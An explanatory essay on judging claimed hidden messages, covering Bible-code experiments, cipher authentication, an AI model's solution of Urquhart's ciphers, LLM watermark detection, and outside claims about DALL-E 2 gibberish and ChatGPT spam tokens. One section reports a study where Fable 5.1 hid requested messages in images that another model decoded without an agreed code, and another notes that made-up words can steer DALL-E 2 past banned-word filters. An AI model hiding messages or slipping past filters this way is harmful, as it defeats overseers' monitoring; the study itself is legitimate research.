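A defender of the codes could reply that Emanuel had followed his own habits instead of the conventions of WRR's first list, which the code follows. The critics therefore re-enacted the second experiment. They applied WRR's rule for choosing the rabbis but corrected the mistakes, which gave 33 names. Emanuel studied the spelling rules and appellations of the first list and tried to continue them. For the dates, the critics used the encyclopedia except where Emanuel found an error, an additional date or a reason for doubt. The smallest rank in the re-enactment was 0.254.

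The critics then noticed that Emanuel had used fewer articles than WRR and had sometimes abbreviated "Rabbi" to one letter. They told him, and he changed some of his entries. The four ranks became 0.154, 0.054, 0.089 and 0.017, or 0.066 overall after the Bonferroni correction. Under a strict plan, the critics could not have intervened, and they concede that doing so made the list less independent. But they reported both versions, and the change worked against their position. A few articles and abbreviations made the smallest rank about 15 times stronger, which also shows how sensitive the method is. The adjusted result is still about 4,000 times weaker than 1 in 60,000.

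WRR's own decisions may have helped even this result, because the re-enactment reused their range of entry lengths, their four statistics and their permutation test. With only P1 and P2, the overall figure is 0.108. With the two versions of Diaconis's test, it is 0.647 and 0.743. Witztum later argued that the critics had conducted the experiment improperly and that it supports the codes. *Statistical Science publishes Bible Codes Refutation* links to the critics' reply of July 2001, in which they reject his argument.

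Emanuel's lists cannot rule out every possible code. WRR's result depends on a handful of appellations, and a historian who preferred other spellings could miss a code that used only WRR's. But WRR had presented their names as an objective sample. If the effect disappears when another expert is given the same task, it depends on one particular list of names, and the idea of a code gives no reason to prefer that list.

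### Cities, years and books

The other well-known result in favour of the codes came from Gans, who kept WRR's names for all 66 rabbis but replaced the dates with the places where the rabbis were born or died. His 1995 preprint reported a very strong effect, which McKay puts at around one in a million. The place names came from Zvi Inbal, a lecturer on the codes and a friend of Witztum. McKay writes in *The rise and fall of the Gans experiment* that Gans received the complicated rules behind them only after running the experiment. Place names leave a lot of room for choice. Szpiro (2006), in *The Secret Life of Numbers*, gives the example of a German town that a Hebrew writer could spell as Regensburg, Regenspurg or Regenspurk. Gans withdrew the preprint, checked the data again and announced an even stronger result, but McKay says Gans refused to show the critics the new data.

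Barry Simon designed a simpler version of the test. His assistants copied every city that the encyclopedia named as a place where a rabbi was born, died, lived, worked or studied, exactly as spelled there and without any prefix. They did the same with the *Encyclopaedia Hebraica*, Gans's other source. Neither list produced a significant result. The critics also ran a version closer to Gans's procedure, which used only places of birth and death, combined the two lists and added two prefixes meaning "community of". The ranks on P4 were 0.550 and 0.117. Witztum later found quite a few mistakes in Simon's data, mostly because the assistants had misunderstood their instructions. McKay reports that correcting them did not improve the result.

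Bar-Natan, McKay and Alec Gindis came closest to preregistration. They replaced the dates with the years of birth and death in one test and with the titles of the rabbis' books in another, and they published mechanical rules for collecting the data in advance. The critics also tried WRR's original names and dates on the other four books of the Torah, where no new choices were necessary. The table shows the smallest rank from each test:

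| Test | First list | Second list |
|---|---|---|
| Cities, WRR's encyclopedia | 0.133 | 0.324 |
| Cities, *Encyclopaedia Hebraica* | 0.324 | 0.052 |
| Years of birth and death | 0.050 | 0.053 |
| Titles of books | 0.981 | 0.228 |
| Names and dates in Exodus | 0.021 | 0.101 |
| Names and dates in Leviticus | 0.695 | 0.847 |
| Names and dates in Numbers | 0.0046 | 0.663 |
| Names and dates in Deuteronomy | 0.066 | 0.728 |

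The figures for the years look almost significant, but each is the best of six, and six independent tests have about a one in four chance of producing at least one rank of 0.05 or less. The 0.0046 in Numbers is more striking, but it is the best of 32 ranks, four for each list in each of the four books, and the Bonferroni correction raises it to 0.15. The first list nevertheless does fairly well in three of the four books. McKay and colleagues suggest that this may come from the word list, since some pairings have an advantage in any text. That is plausible, but they didn't show it. It is also a reminder that WRR's test can give misleading results even when nobody adjusts the data to the text being searched.

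Another test followed up Rips's observation that the name of the Zionist leader Theodor Herzl lies near his date of birth. In advance, James Price of Temple Baptist Seminary defined a list of all Israeli presidents, prime ministers and speakers of parliament, with the dates of their birth, first inauguration and death. The Academy of the Hebrew Language advised on how to write the dates. The ranks were 0.512 on P1 and 0.768 on P2. With WRR's way of writing dates, they were 0.155 and 0.044.

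### The committee at the Hebrew University

Supporters of the codes had reason to distrust all these tests, because opponents had designed them. A committee at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem tried to find a procedure both sides could accept. *Findings of the Committee to Investigate the Gans-Inbal Results* (Aumann and Furstenberg, 2004) dates the committee's formation to 1996. People call it the Gans committee, although Gans was not a member. Aumann, who won the 2005 Nobel Prize in economics, chaired it. The other members were Rips, Bar-Natan, the mathematician Hillel Furstenberg and the chemist Isaak Lapides, whom Rips had invited.

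*Why the "impartial" committee keeps under wraps the results* (The Panda's Thumb, 2004) points out that only Bar-Natan was a clear opponent of the codes on the committee. The article also wrongly accuses the committee of suppressing its report, which had come out several months earlier. Gindis, an opponent of the codes, and Aish HaTorah, a religious organisation that promotes them, both contributed money for the experts.

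The committee members could not agree on one design, so they planned two experiments. The "fresh" experiment kept only Gans's theme, while the "replicative" one followed his rules as closely as possible but used human experts in place of encyclopedias (Bar-Natan 2002, *The Gans Report*). Furstenberg, whom the others considered the most objective member, chose six experts and kept their names secret. The experts did not know how the committee would analyse their data.

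For the replication experiment, Rips suggested dividing the work. One expert would identify the places, another would supply the names that Jewish communities there had used, and a third would settle the spelling, so that nobody could control the whole list. The committee wrote instructions for each stage and prepared its final report with the results left blank.

In July 2002 McKay ran the permutation test, and Witztum confirmed his figures. The threshold for success was 0.001. The true pairing ranked 463,406th out of a million in the fresh experiment and 578,075th in the replicative one. McKay's summary gives the second result as 0.617 instead of 0.578 and doesn't explain the difference, but both values are near the middle of the range.

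### The dissents

Aumann and Furstenberg inserted the results into the report and signed it. Bar-Natan and Rips had resigned from the committee by then, and Lapides refused to sign. Aumann, Furstenberg and colleagues published the arguments on both sides as separate essays in *Analyses of the "Gans" Committee Report*.

Lapides and Witztum objected that the experts' work was full of errors and that the committee had not followed its own protocol. Many of their examples are hard to dispute. One expert confused Rabbi Shalom Sharabi with Rabbi Shalom Shabazi, and another list had the Spanish towns of Toledo and Tudela mixed up. The first expert in the replicative experiment admitted six mistakes. The second received his instructions orally, and the committee's representatives then brought in three more experts whom the protocol didn't mention. The representatives could no longer remember exactly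 what they had asked these three to do. In the fresh experiment, the expert prepared only one of the two lists he had been asked for and left out prefixes such as "the city of", though the protocol didn't say how to use them.

Furstenberg, who had carried out the plan, gave reasons for the changes. The second expert was supposed to know when each rabbi lived, but this usually let him guess who the rabbi was, so Furstenberg asked for the names used in all periods. The spelling rules required the correct pronunciation, but for most places the experts could work out the pronunciation only from the spelling. These problems would have been hard to foresee. More importantly, the committee compiled the data before anyone ran the analysis, so the changes could not have been a response to a disappointing result.

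To test whether the errors could have hidden a real effect, McKay scrambled the letters of some of the place names in Gans's data, ten times for each of several error rates. He found that only an impossibly high rate would produce results like the committee's. He also compared the names that only one side had used. Those that only Gans had used ranked 4th in a million. Those that Furstenberg or his experts had supplied and Gans had not used ranked 996,092nd, which is much worse than chance would usually give. Merely wrong names should have scored about average. One would expect a very poor score if somebody had tried such names and rejected them because they failed. McKay rightly calls this only "some support" for that explanation, because a rank this bad still turns up by chance about once in 250 tries.

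Witztum also revised the fresh experiment himself. He added three special names of Jewish communities, put two prefixes meaning "community of" before the names, and applied the spelling rules that the committee had adopted for the other experiment. These changes gave ranks between 0.0006 and 0.006 on P2 and P4. He hadn't invented the spelling rules or the prefixes, and the instructions had asked for a list of communities. But he decided to combine these changes after the original list had failed, and he left the replicative list alone because he thought it could not be fixed. Correcting for the four figures he reports raises the best one to about 0.0024, which does not meet the committee's threshold.

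Witztum's essay shows how hard it would be for any experiment to count against the codes. He writes that only accurate data have a good chance of succeeding, so he can always attribute a failure to inaccurate data. He also complains, fairly, that the committee never stated what the replicative experiment was meant to reveal. He lists the possible outcomes himself, and says that if the new data differed from Gans's and the experiment failed, Gans's success had depended on particular choices. That is what happened, but Witztum argues that the errors prevent anyone from drawing this conclusion. The two sides could have agreed beforehand on how many errors would make the experiment invalid, and on who would count them.

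Aumann accepted that there were mistakes but denied that they made the work worthless. The committee had asked whether one could verify a code with the available methods, which included fallible experts. He wrote that he had followed the research for almost twenty years and had long considered the case for the codes "ironclad". The critics convinced him that someone could have manipulated the data, but not that anyone had. Because he knew the people involved, he found deliberate manipulation hard to believe, but he found a code even harder to believe. After an experiment he supervised failed to confirm the codes, he returned to his original view that they were improbable. He had expected from the start that the experiment would change almost nobody's mind.

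The committee wanted a test whose success would be credible and whose failure would be decisive. Furstenberg pointed out that the first was fairly easy to achieve, because independent experts and secrecy left little opportunity to tune the data, but the second was much harder, because nobody could be sure that the experts had given the computer the right names.

### Does preregistration work?

Medicine offers the best-known comparison. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large American trials of drugs and dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 showed a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published later, only 2 did. Researchers had registered all of the later trials in advance and none of the earlier ones. Twelve of the later trials showed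 a benefit on some other cardiovascular measure, which the researchers could have reported as the main outcome if they had been free to choose it afterwards.

Kaplan and Irvin compared two periods, so their study can't separate the effect of registration from other changes around 2000. Ordinary treatment improved, for instance, which made it harder for a new drug to show a benefit. They checked whether the later trials had used placebos less often or had different sponsors, and neither explained the decline.

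Psychologists have gone further with registered reports, in which a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study before the authors collect the data. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary papers. Of the ordinary papers, 96% confirmed their first hypothesis, compared with only 44% of the registered reports. Some of this difference has causes other than tuning. Journals are less likely to publish failures when they review a study after it is finished, and researchers may choose the new format for hypotheses they already doubt. Many of the registered reports also repeated earlier studies. Still, a success rate of 96% is too high to be a fair record of what psychologists test. In machine learning, a 2020 NeurIPS workshop tried a similar format, with reviewers judging proposals before the authors ran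 the experiments.

Szollosi, Kellen and colleagues (2020) object in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* that a plan cannot repair a weak theory. If no prediction follows from a theory, researchers have to invent one, and it remains arbitrary even if they publish it in advance. The Bible codes have this problem. Furstenberg writes that nobody knows which events a divine author would have chosen to encode, or in what form. Simon once asked Rips how many failed searches, and of what kind, would refute the codes. Rips called the question interesting but had no answer.

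The objection is strong when a test fails, because a believer can always say that the plan named the wrong words, but it is weaker when a test succeeds. Suppose an independent historian had deposited a third list in 1990, Diaconis and WRR had agreed on the program, and the result had again been 1 in 60,000. The theory would have been just as vague, but nobody could have attributed the result to the choice of names. The critics would have had to look for a fault in the permutation test or take the code seriously.

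## What separates a real hidden message from one read into the text

People have also looked for hidden messages in Shakespeare, usually to prove that somebody else wrote the plays. In *The Shakespearean Ciphers Examined* (1958), the American codebreakers William and Elizebeth Friedman showed that many of these ciphers were worthless. To do this, they had to set out tests for a genuine cipher, which apply just as well to the Torah or a chatbot's answer.

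### The Friedmans' tests

*A Demonstrably Valid Cipher* summarises tests for both the message and the method. The message must make sense in the language its author supposedly used. "Hearts green slow mud" fails because it is ungrammatical, and "Pain is a brown Sunday" fails because it means nothing. The message can be a lie, because judging its truth is not the cryptologist's job. The method can be simple or complicated, but its rules must be unambiguous, and anyone who knows them must be able to apply them without exceptions, so that two people who follow them get the same message.

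The *Hypnerotomachia Poliphili*, a book from 1499, contains a real hidden message. The first letters of its 38 chapters spell POLIAM FRATER FRANCISCVS COLVMNA PERAMAVIT, which is Latin for "Brother Francesco Colonna madly loved Polia". The message uses each of these letters once, in order.

*A Demonstrably Valid Cipher* also puts the chance of getting just the first six letters, POLIAM, at about 1 in 100 million, based on how often words in the Latin Bible begin with each letter. But this is the chance of one particular message, and a different sentence would have been equally convincing. In *A Brief Guide to the Authentication of Cryptanalytic Claims*, Shapiro found the same mistake in every probability calculation he saw from people promoting dubious ciphers, who should have calculated the chance of getting any acceptable message.

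Shapiro's main example is R. H. Winnick, a literary scholar who noticed that three lines of Shakespeare's sonnets contain, twice over, all the letters of WRIOTHESLEY, the Earl of Southampton's family name. Winnick then found such lines about as often in sonnets by other poets. He kept his theory anyway, arguing that the letters stood close together and that the three lines were especially important. Shapiro replies that people can nearly always find a reason like this afterwards.

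### How much text a solution needs

In 1949 the mathematician Claude Shannon worked out how long a coded text must be before an accidental solution becomes unlikely. The length depends on how many keys are possible and how rare sensible text is. A key is the secret setting, such as a table of letter replacements, that turns the coded text back into the message.

It helps to count in bits, where b bits stand for 2^b possibilities. A letter from a 26-letter alphabet has log₂ 26 = 4.70 bits, so there are 2^(4.70n) strings of n letters. Very few of them are sensible English. Shapiro assumes that English is 75% redundant, which leaves 1.17 bits per letter and thus 2^(1.17n) sensible texts. A random string of n letters therefore makes sense with a probability of 2^(−3.53n). If there are 2^H keys to try, then

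```
expected accidental solutions = 2^(H − 3.53n)
```

This number equals 1 when n = H/3.53, a length called the unicity distance. Shorter texts usually have several sensible solutions, and much longer ones have only the right one.

In a simple substitution cipher, each letter of the alphabet always stands for the same other letter. There are 26! possible keys, or 88.4 bits, so the unicity distance is 88.4/3.53, or about 25 letters.

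| Length of the coded text | Expected accidental solutions |
|---|---|
| 15 letters | about 47 billion |
| 25 letters | about 1 |
| 40 letters | about 1 in 8 quadrillion |

Shapiro wants a safety margin, because estimates of redundancy vary and real messages contain spelling mistakes. One published formula raises the minimum from 25 letters to 31. He suggests that cryptologists might instead require 50% more than the unicity distance, which would be 38 letters.

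A very short hidden message can be convincing if there are few possible keys. Around 1597, a reader of Edmund Spenser's poem *The Faerie Queene* wrote YB: YRFGRE in the margin. Moving every letter 12 places along the 24-letter alphabet of the time gives LO: LESTER, meaning Lord Leicester, a friend of Elizabeth I. The key is the size of the shift, and there are only 24 possible shifts. Shapiro puts the chance of an accident at 1 in 458,000, even assuming that 10,000 different messages would have made sense.

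Every free choice the solver makes counts as part of the key. In a late 16th-century dialogue on love, the first letters of a fourteen-line poem spell THOMAS SEBILLET, which is how scholars identified the author. Shapiro supposes they might have checked the first and last letters of five poems, or ten places. If they could instead have taken any of ten letters from each line, they would have had 10^14 options, or 46.5 bits. The unicity distance would then be 13 letters, and a 14-letter name would prove very little.

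For an ELS, the key is a starting letter and a skip. An eight-letter word has about 13 billion possible keys in the Torah, or 33.6 bits, so the unicity distance is 9.5 letters if Hebrew is as redundant as English. Hebrew is probably less redundant because it omits most vowels, which would make the distance longer. Yitzhak Rabin's name has eight letters, too few by this standard even before we count Drosnin's freedom to look for other names.

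A proper decipherment also accounts for every character of the coded text. In *A Typology of Pseudo-Cryptology*, Láng objects that the Bible codes explain a few letters and ignore the rest. He compares them to reading every third letter of GENERALIZATION, which gives NAZI (geNerAliZatIon) and leaves ten letters unexplained.

Even if the effect WRR reported had been real, it would have been a statistical pattern, with no message to decipher in this sense. The names and dates came from outside Genesis, and the program only measured how close together their ELSs lay. Someone who knew the method but not the list could not have read a single rabbi's name out of the text, because nothing distinguishes those ELSs from all the others.

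### A cipher of 64 numbers

In August 2026 Claude Fable 5.1, a language model from Anthropic, solved the Cyphral Distich, a cipher that had been unsolved for centuries. It consists of two lines of 32 numbers at the end of *Logopandecteision*, a 1653 book by the Scottish royalist Sir Thomas Urquhart. Jaff (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.1 Solves the Cyphral Distich*, describes asking the model to choose an unsolved cipher and solve it. After choosing this one, the model took 44 minutes to solve it.

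A simple rule turns the numbers into letters, using the 32 numbered petitions just before them in the book. The first number in each line refers to a word in the first petition, the second number to a word in the second petition, and so on. The solver takes the first letter of each word. The first line starts with 5, 3 and 27. The fifth word of the first petition begins with O, the third word of the second with G, and the 27th word of the third with O. The whole line reads "O GOD UPHOLD KING CHARLS THE SECOND AND". The second line, which ends in "LAND", is a prayer for God to put him in charge of the whole country.

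The message easily passes the Friedmans' tests. Its 64 letters, at 3.53 bits each, provide 226 bits, which is more than enough. Fable tried other approaches and looked at other ciphers first, but it would have needed about 2^226 attempts, a 69-digit number, to expect one accidental solution of this length. Some letters begin words more often than others, which lowers the figure, but far too little to matter. The lines also rhyme, as a distich (a couplet) should, although the rule doesn't force them to.

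Fable had a little freedom in counting words. Jaff notes that one letter comes out right only if the Latin phrase "hinc inde" counts as a single word. If Fable could have moved each number by up to one word in either direction, it would have had 3^64 options, or 101 bits, which 29 letters are enough to offset. But if it could have picked any word from each petition, it could have spelled almost anything.

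Urquhart's book *The Jewel* (1652) allowed a test on different material, because it contains another unsolved cipher, the Cyphral Octastich, made up of 285 numbers. The same idea, applied to pages instead of petitions, produces an eight-line prayer for Charles II. This solution is less tidy. Of the 275 readable letters, 44 come from words one to three places away from the word the number indicates, which Fable attributed to hyphens and other details of transcription. All the pages are off by one from the 159th number on, and nine letters read CONERTHTO, which means nothing.

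We can count these exceptions as part of the key. Choosing which 44 numbers to adjust, and by how much, takes about 284 bits, the equivalent of 80 letters, which still leaves plenty of text. Another piece of evidence doesn't depend on the meaning: in the other 231 cases, the number leads to the first word on its page that begins with the required letter. Somebody enciphering by hand would read from the top of the page and stop at the first suitable word, but we wouldn't expect an accidental solution to match this pattern so closely.

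In *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher*, Schneier (2026) took Fable's solution as a sign that AI is good at tasks that involve a lot of searching and testing. The same ability would produce many false solutions to puzzles that allow a wide range of answers. Jaff had told Fable to avoid such puzzles.

The remaining doubts are mostly about the source. Book ciphers depend on the exact edition and on how one counts the words, and Jaff cites an 1834 edition for the Distich. KC (2026), a reader commenting on Schneier's post, pointed to a report that the British Library's copy of the 1653 book lacks the numbers. Another commenter, kjfriedo, wrote that a copy in the National Library of Scotland has them, and that a 1652 copy of *The Jewel* in Glasgow contains the Octastich and yields the same CONERTHTO. In November David Oranchak, who had helped solve a cipher by the Zodiac Killer, wrote that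 both solutions appear to be correct but that he could trace the Distich only to the 1834 edition.

An anonymous commenter tried to explain the nine unreadable letters by proposing that "Conerth" was a variant of a noble family's name. This may be right, but if solvers could explain every failure this way, the rule would no longer be fixed.

A valid solution shows that somebody put the message there, but not who or when. Láng discusses the Beale ciphers, three sheets of numbers that supposedly describe a buried treasure. In the 1880s James Ward published a solution to one of them that used the Declaration of Independence as its key. Cryptologists who repeated his work got a much less readable text, because the numbers contain counting mistakes and fit a particular version of the Declaration. Ward had used the same version and made the same mistakes, so he may well have written the cipher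 himself.

### Could Genesis have preserved a code?

A counting mistake in a book cipher usually spoils one letter, but a scribe who adds or drops a single letter anywhere between the first and last letters of an ELS breaks its even spacing and destroys the whole word.

The ELSs that contribute most to WRR's result together span most of Genesis. An ELS that stretched across half of the book would have about a one in a thousand chance of surviving ten random deletions. When McKay and colleagues deleted ten random letters from the book's 78,064, the result for the second list weakened by an average factor of 4,000. Deleting 50 letters eliminated it completely. For the first list, ten deletions were enough on average to eliminate the result.

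WRR used an edition that Koren Publishers compiled in 1962 from several differing sources. The oldest surviving pieces of Genesis are fragments among the Dead Sea Scrolls, dating from the third century BC to the first century AD. They differ from today's text by between 1 letter in 1,200 and 1 letter in 20, or 65 to 3,900 letters over the whole book. Spelling had probably changed a great deal before then. The earliest Hebrew inscriptions have almost no vowel letters, while every known version of the Bible uses them, though inconsistently. Restoring the old spelling throughout Genesis would change thousands of letters without affecting the meaning.

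Complete editions are much closer to one another, because scribes standardised the text between about the eighth and tenth centuries. McKay and colleagues ran WRR's test on several of them. This table shows the best of the four permutation ranks for each list:

| Edition | Letters that differ from Koren | First list | Second list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koren | 0 | 0.000038 | 0.0000006 |
| Yemenite | 3 | 0.0014 | 0.0000019 |
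| Sassoon | 11 | 0.43 | 0.00023 |
| Leningrad Codex | 22 | 0.0076 | 0.0013 |
| Hilleli | 43 | 0.0021 | 0.00064 |

The second list does worse in every other edition, but its result doesn't disappear, even though the deletion experiment might suggest it would. Additions and deletions partly cancel out, and their effect depends heavily on whether they fall within the few ELSs that matter. The scrolls and the history of spelling are therefore stronger evidence against an ancient code than these editions are.

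In Genesis, the Yemenite edition differs from Koren in three places, and experts consider the Yemenite version more likely to be correct in each. If Genesis carried a message, correcting the text should make the message clearer. But each of the three corrections, made on its own, weakens the result for both lists.

One defence is that today's codes are the remains of a much stronger pattern. If so, copying errors would have destroyed long ELSs more often than short ones, so the short ones should now show the effect best. McKay and colleagues repeated the test on the first list, leaving out every ELS that spans more than 2,000 letters, and all four ranks were above 0.15.

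These arguments make it very unlikely that anyone put a code into the original text and that scribes then passed it down intact. They don't count against the belief that the author of Genesis foresaw both the rabbis and the Koren edition.

### Watermarks and their keys

The developer of a watermark fixes the rule before the text exists. In an early scheme from 2023, the secret key and the preceding token determine which tokens the model slightly favours at each step. A detector with the key counts the favoured tokens and calculates

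```
z = (G − gT) / √(T × g × (1 − g))
```

Here T is the number of tokens in the text, G is the number of favoured tokens, and g is the share of favoured tokens expected without a watermark. The top of the fraction is the surplus and the bottom is the standard deviation of the count, so z is the surplus in standard deviations.

Suppose a text has 200 tokens, of which half would be favoured by chance, and the detector counts 130 favoured tokens. The surplus is 30, the standard deviation is √50 = 7.07, and z is 4.24. Chance alone would produce a surplus this large about once in 90,000 texts. The calculation treats the tokens as independent, so the result can be misleading for a text that keeps repeating the same phrases.

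The 1 in 90,000 figure is valid only if the tester had the key beforehand. Someone who tries 100,000 keys on an ordinary text should find about one that works this well, and has a 67% chance of finding at least one by the look-elsewhere formula. Shannon's method gives the same answer, since the choice among 100,000 keys amounts to 16.6 bits and the evidence to 16.5, which puts the text at about the unicity distance.

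More text from the same model can settle the question. If the key is right, about 65% of the tokens should still be favoured, or around 260 in a text of 400. That gives a z-score of 6, which chance would produce about once in a billion texts. If the key fit the earlier tokens by chance, about 100 of the next 200 tokens should be favoured.

Watermarks are now in commercial use. Google uses one called SynthID in its Gemini app. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and its sister model Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026. InternetUA's *Модель Claude Fable 5.1 за 44 хвилини розгадала шифр* (2026), an article in Ukrainian, calls them Anthropic's first models with invisible watermarks but doesn't explain how the marks work. The formula above is for the 2023 scheme, and a watermark that works differently needs its own test.

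### Fifty pictures with a message

Language models can also hide messages when someone asks them to. For *How does Fable 5.1 hide messages in images?*, Kezin, 13ryanC and colleagues (2026) gave Fable 5.1 fifty short messages and asked it to hide each one in a picture, without telling it how. Fable draws by writing a file that specifies every shape, so it controls every height, angle and colour. In 33 of the 50 pictures, it used the heights of a row of objects to represent letters, and 23 of these were city skylines at night. *Anthropic's AI Hid a Secret Message in the Stars* (Dellinger, 2026) describes a lake scene whose stars contain the sentence "The monster acts on the moonshine module".

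The researchers then showed screenshots of the pictures to a fresh copy of Fable, which had no access to the first session, and asked whether there was a message and what it was. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could read them too, deciphering 44 of the 50, according to Loupia (2026) in *Une IA d'Anthropic cache un message dans les étoiles*.

These readings can't be lucky guesses, because the researchers chose the messages beforehand and the sentence about the monster has 34 letters, or 120 bits. The two models had not agreed on a code, but Fable used the same kind of encoding so often that a reader had few rules to try.

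The 44 successes measure how well GPT-6 Astra reads pictures that contain a message. All 50 pictures contained one, so the test could not penalize a model for reporting messages that weren't there. Using such a model as a detector would also require its error rate on ordinary pictures, as negative controls. Suppose that one picture in a thousand hides a message, and that the model finds 88% of the messages but also reports one in 5% of the ordinary pictures. It would raise more than 50 false alarms for every message it found.

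Someone can also hide a message so well that an outsider cannot detect it, as Scientific American's *AI Could Smuggle Secret Messages in Memes* explains. A search that finds nothing therefore does not prove that the text contains no hidden message.

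## Claims by users and outside researchers about secret words and characters

People outside the AI companies can see a model's output, but usually not its weights, its training data or the company's logs. When a strange word or character turns up, they have to work out from the output alone whether it means anything. Unlike readers of Genesis, though, they can ask the model for more text.

### A vocabulary for DALL-E 2

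DALL-E 2, an OpenAI model from 2022, turned written descriptions into pictures. When a picture called for writing, it usually drew gibberish. Daras and Dimakis (2022) argued in *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2* that this gibberish belonged to a vocabulary the model seemed to have developed internally.

They asked for "Two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles", then used the nonsense words in the resulting picture as new prompts. "Vicootes" produced vegetables and "Apoploe vesrreaitais" produced birds. The nonsense from a picture of two whales talking about food produced seafood. The prompt "Apoploe vesrreaitais eating Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons" combined nonsense phrases and produced birds eating bugs in at least some of the pictures.

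Daras and Dimakis were open about how much freedom they had. Gibberish in a picture is hard to read, and they qualified their transcription of the whales' words with "or at least something close to that". They tried various texts and selected words from them, but didn't report how many failed. The long phrase for bugs produced bugs or pests about half the time and mostly other animals otherwise. In some artistic styles, the phrase for birds produced flying insects, so its meaning widened to "something that flies". The farmers' caption mentioned vegetables but not birds, and Daras and Dimakis suggested that the farmers might be discussing birds that interfere with their vegetables. If the phrase had produced rabbits or rain instead, a similar explanation would have been just as easy to find.

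DALL-E 2 also produced a picture for any word, so every word appeared to have a meaning. It used another program, CLIP, to turn each description into a list of numbers, and the same description always gave the same numbers. A meaningless word could therefore repeatedly produce similar pictures because its numbers happened to be close to those for "bird". Daras and Dimakis suspected that their phrases worked this way.

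In *Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words*, Millière (2022) suggested a possible reason why the numbers might be close. CLIP splits unfamiliar words into pieces, and "Apoploe" may share its first pieces with Apodidae and Ploceidae, the Latin names for the swift and weaver families. The explanation is plausible, but he too found the match after the fact, and there are more than 200 bird families to choose from. A direct test would be to build new nonsense words from the same pieces and see whether they also produce birds.

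Daras and Dimakis were right that some nonsense words reliably steer DALL-E 2, and that a filter for banned words could miss them. It is much less clear that the words had the same meaning when the model wrote them, as the term "vocabulary" implies. The vegetables and the seafood fit their captions, but the birds don't. Millière notes that most of the gibberish doesn't seem tied to any particular subject.

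A version of WRR's permutation test could have settled this. Researchers would collect the gibberish from, say, 30 captions and generate new pictures from all of it, including the failures. People who didn't know which caption each picture came from would then judge which pictures fit which caption, and the true pairing would have to score better than random re-pairings. Daras and Dimakis called their own study "very preliminary" and did not run such a test.

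### Narrow spaces in ChatGPT's text

Rumi Technologies had firmer evidence for its claim that OpenAI was marking text with narrow no-break spaces, because software can find and count these characters without anyone having to interpret them. The suspicion was also understandable because, as Aragon Research points out, OpenAI had reportedly begun testing watermarks on images shortly before.

A programmer on the forum Hacker News offered a simpler explanation in the discussion *New ChatGPT Models Seem to Leave Watermarks on Text*. All the examples of these spaces appeared where a careful typesetter might put one to keep a number and the word next to it on the same line, as in "FY 2025" or "$8.7 billion". This also answers the argument that the placement was too systematic to be an accident, since following a typographical rule would produce systematic placement.

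Spaces can carry a message. Another participant recalled that Tesla had used them in internal emails to identify leaks. If a text has 20 places where either kind of space would do, and the writer chooses freely at each, the choices can carry 20 bits, enough for about four letters. They carry nothing if a typographical rule settles every choice. A tester could check this by marking every place where the rule calls for a narrow space before looking at the characters, and then counting the exceptions. Many exceptions that varied with the user or the date would make Rumi's explanation much more likely.

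OpenAI said the spaces were a quirk of reinforcement learning. Only OpenAI is in a position to know, but it gave no evidence for this explanation. It did give evidence about the goblins, by comparing how the scoring rules used in training scored answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" and answers to the same task that didn't. The same comparison would work for the spaces.

Some developers later found the characters in GPT-5's answers as well, and one stopped them by telling the model not to use them. The characters are unlikely to be a deliberate watermark, because anyone can remove them with a one-sentence instruction or search and replace, although a company could still choose a weak watermark.

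Rumi was right that the spaces can indicate that somebody copied text from ChatGPT. But they are weak evidence against a student, for example, because some people type them too. The programmer who suggested the typographical explanation had often typed them.

### Gambling advertisements in code and chat titles

In January 2026 a programmer, Ryan_Rosztoczy1, reported in *Chinese gambling characters in Codex CLI message and code output?* on OpenAI's forum that Codex, the company's programming assistant, was putting Chinese phrases about gambling into its messages and into a file it was editing. A developer described a similar problem in *Is ChatGPT hacked?* in February. GPT-5.2 was supposed to make a tool call, which is an instruction to another program, but it listed Chinese betting sites, with some Thai in between, and then repeated the tool's name until the developer restarted the server.

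From mid-August the phrases also appeared in the titles that ChatGPT gives to conversations, according to *为什么ChatGPT总爱在标题里塞色情赌博小广告？* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site 爱范儿. Pinheiro, a physicist, noticed them after discussing creativity with ChatGPT in Portuguese. In *Chinese Characters in ChatGPT* (2026), he describes a phone notification with three Chinese characters that can mean "lottery online".

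None of these people had been searching for a message, and anyone who reads Chinese can understand the phrases without rearranging letters or choosing a spelling. The look-elsewhere effect therefore matters much less here than it did for Drosnin. But we can't estimate from the reports how common the phrases are, because people post only when they see one.

One forum user thought it "perfectly obvious" that the phrases came from OpenAI's experiments with advertising, and worried that ChatGPT would start putting covert advertisements in its answers. Others suspected an attack. The developer behind *Is ChatGPT hacked?* had checked for this and found that the model had not searched the web, its instructions contained no Chinese, and the account showed no sign of tampering. These findings rule out the easiest ways for an outsider to insert text.

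These phrases would make very poor advertisements, although it was reasonable to worry about hidden advertising. They reached people writing in Japanese or Portuguese and appeared in the middle of computer code. A Chinese forum user offered a better lead, explaining that online lotteries are illegal in mainland China and that their operators flood the internet with such phrases to attract customers.

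Those phrases also got into OpenAI's token vocabulary. A program builds the vocabulary by repeatedly merging the most frequent neighbouring pieces of text in a large collection, so a slogan that thousands of spam pages repeat word for word can end up as a single token. Language Log's *OpenAI's Chinese problem* quotes a journalist who found that the Japanese tokens included many ways to say "thank you", while most of the few long Chinese ones were about pornography or gambling.

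Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, counted them. A panel of six experts labelled OpenAI's Chinese tokens of more than two characters, and a specially trained model labelled those of other developers. "Polluted" tokens also include spam about games and videos, and phrases that make no sense:

| Vocabulary | Gambling | Pornography | All polluted tokens |
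|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and later models | 459 (27.7%) | 219 (13.2%) | 773 (46.6%) |
| Qwen 2, 2.5 and 3 | 13 (0.27%) | 1 (0.02%) | 48 (1.0%) |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 0 | 6 (0.06%) | 17 (0.17%) |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

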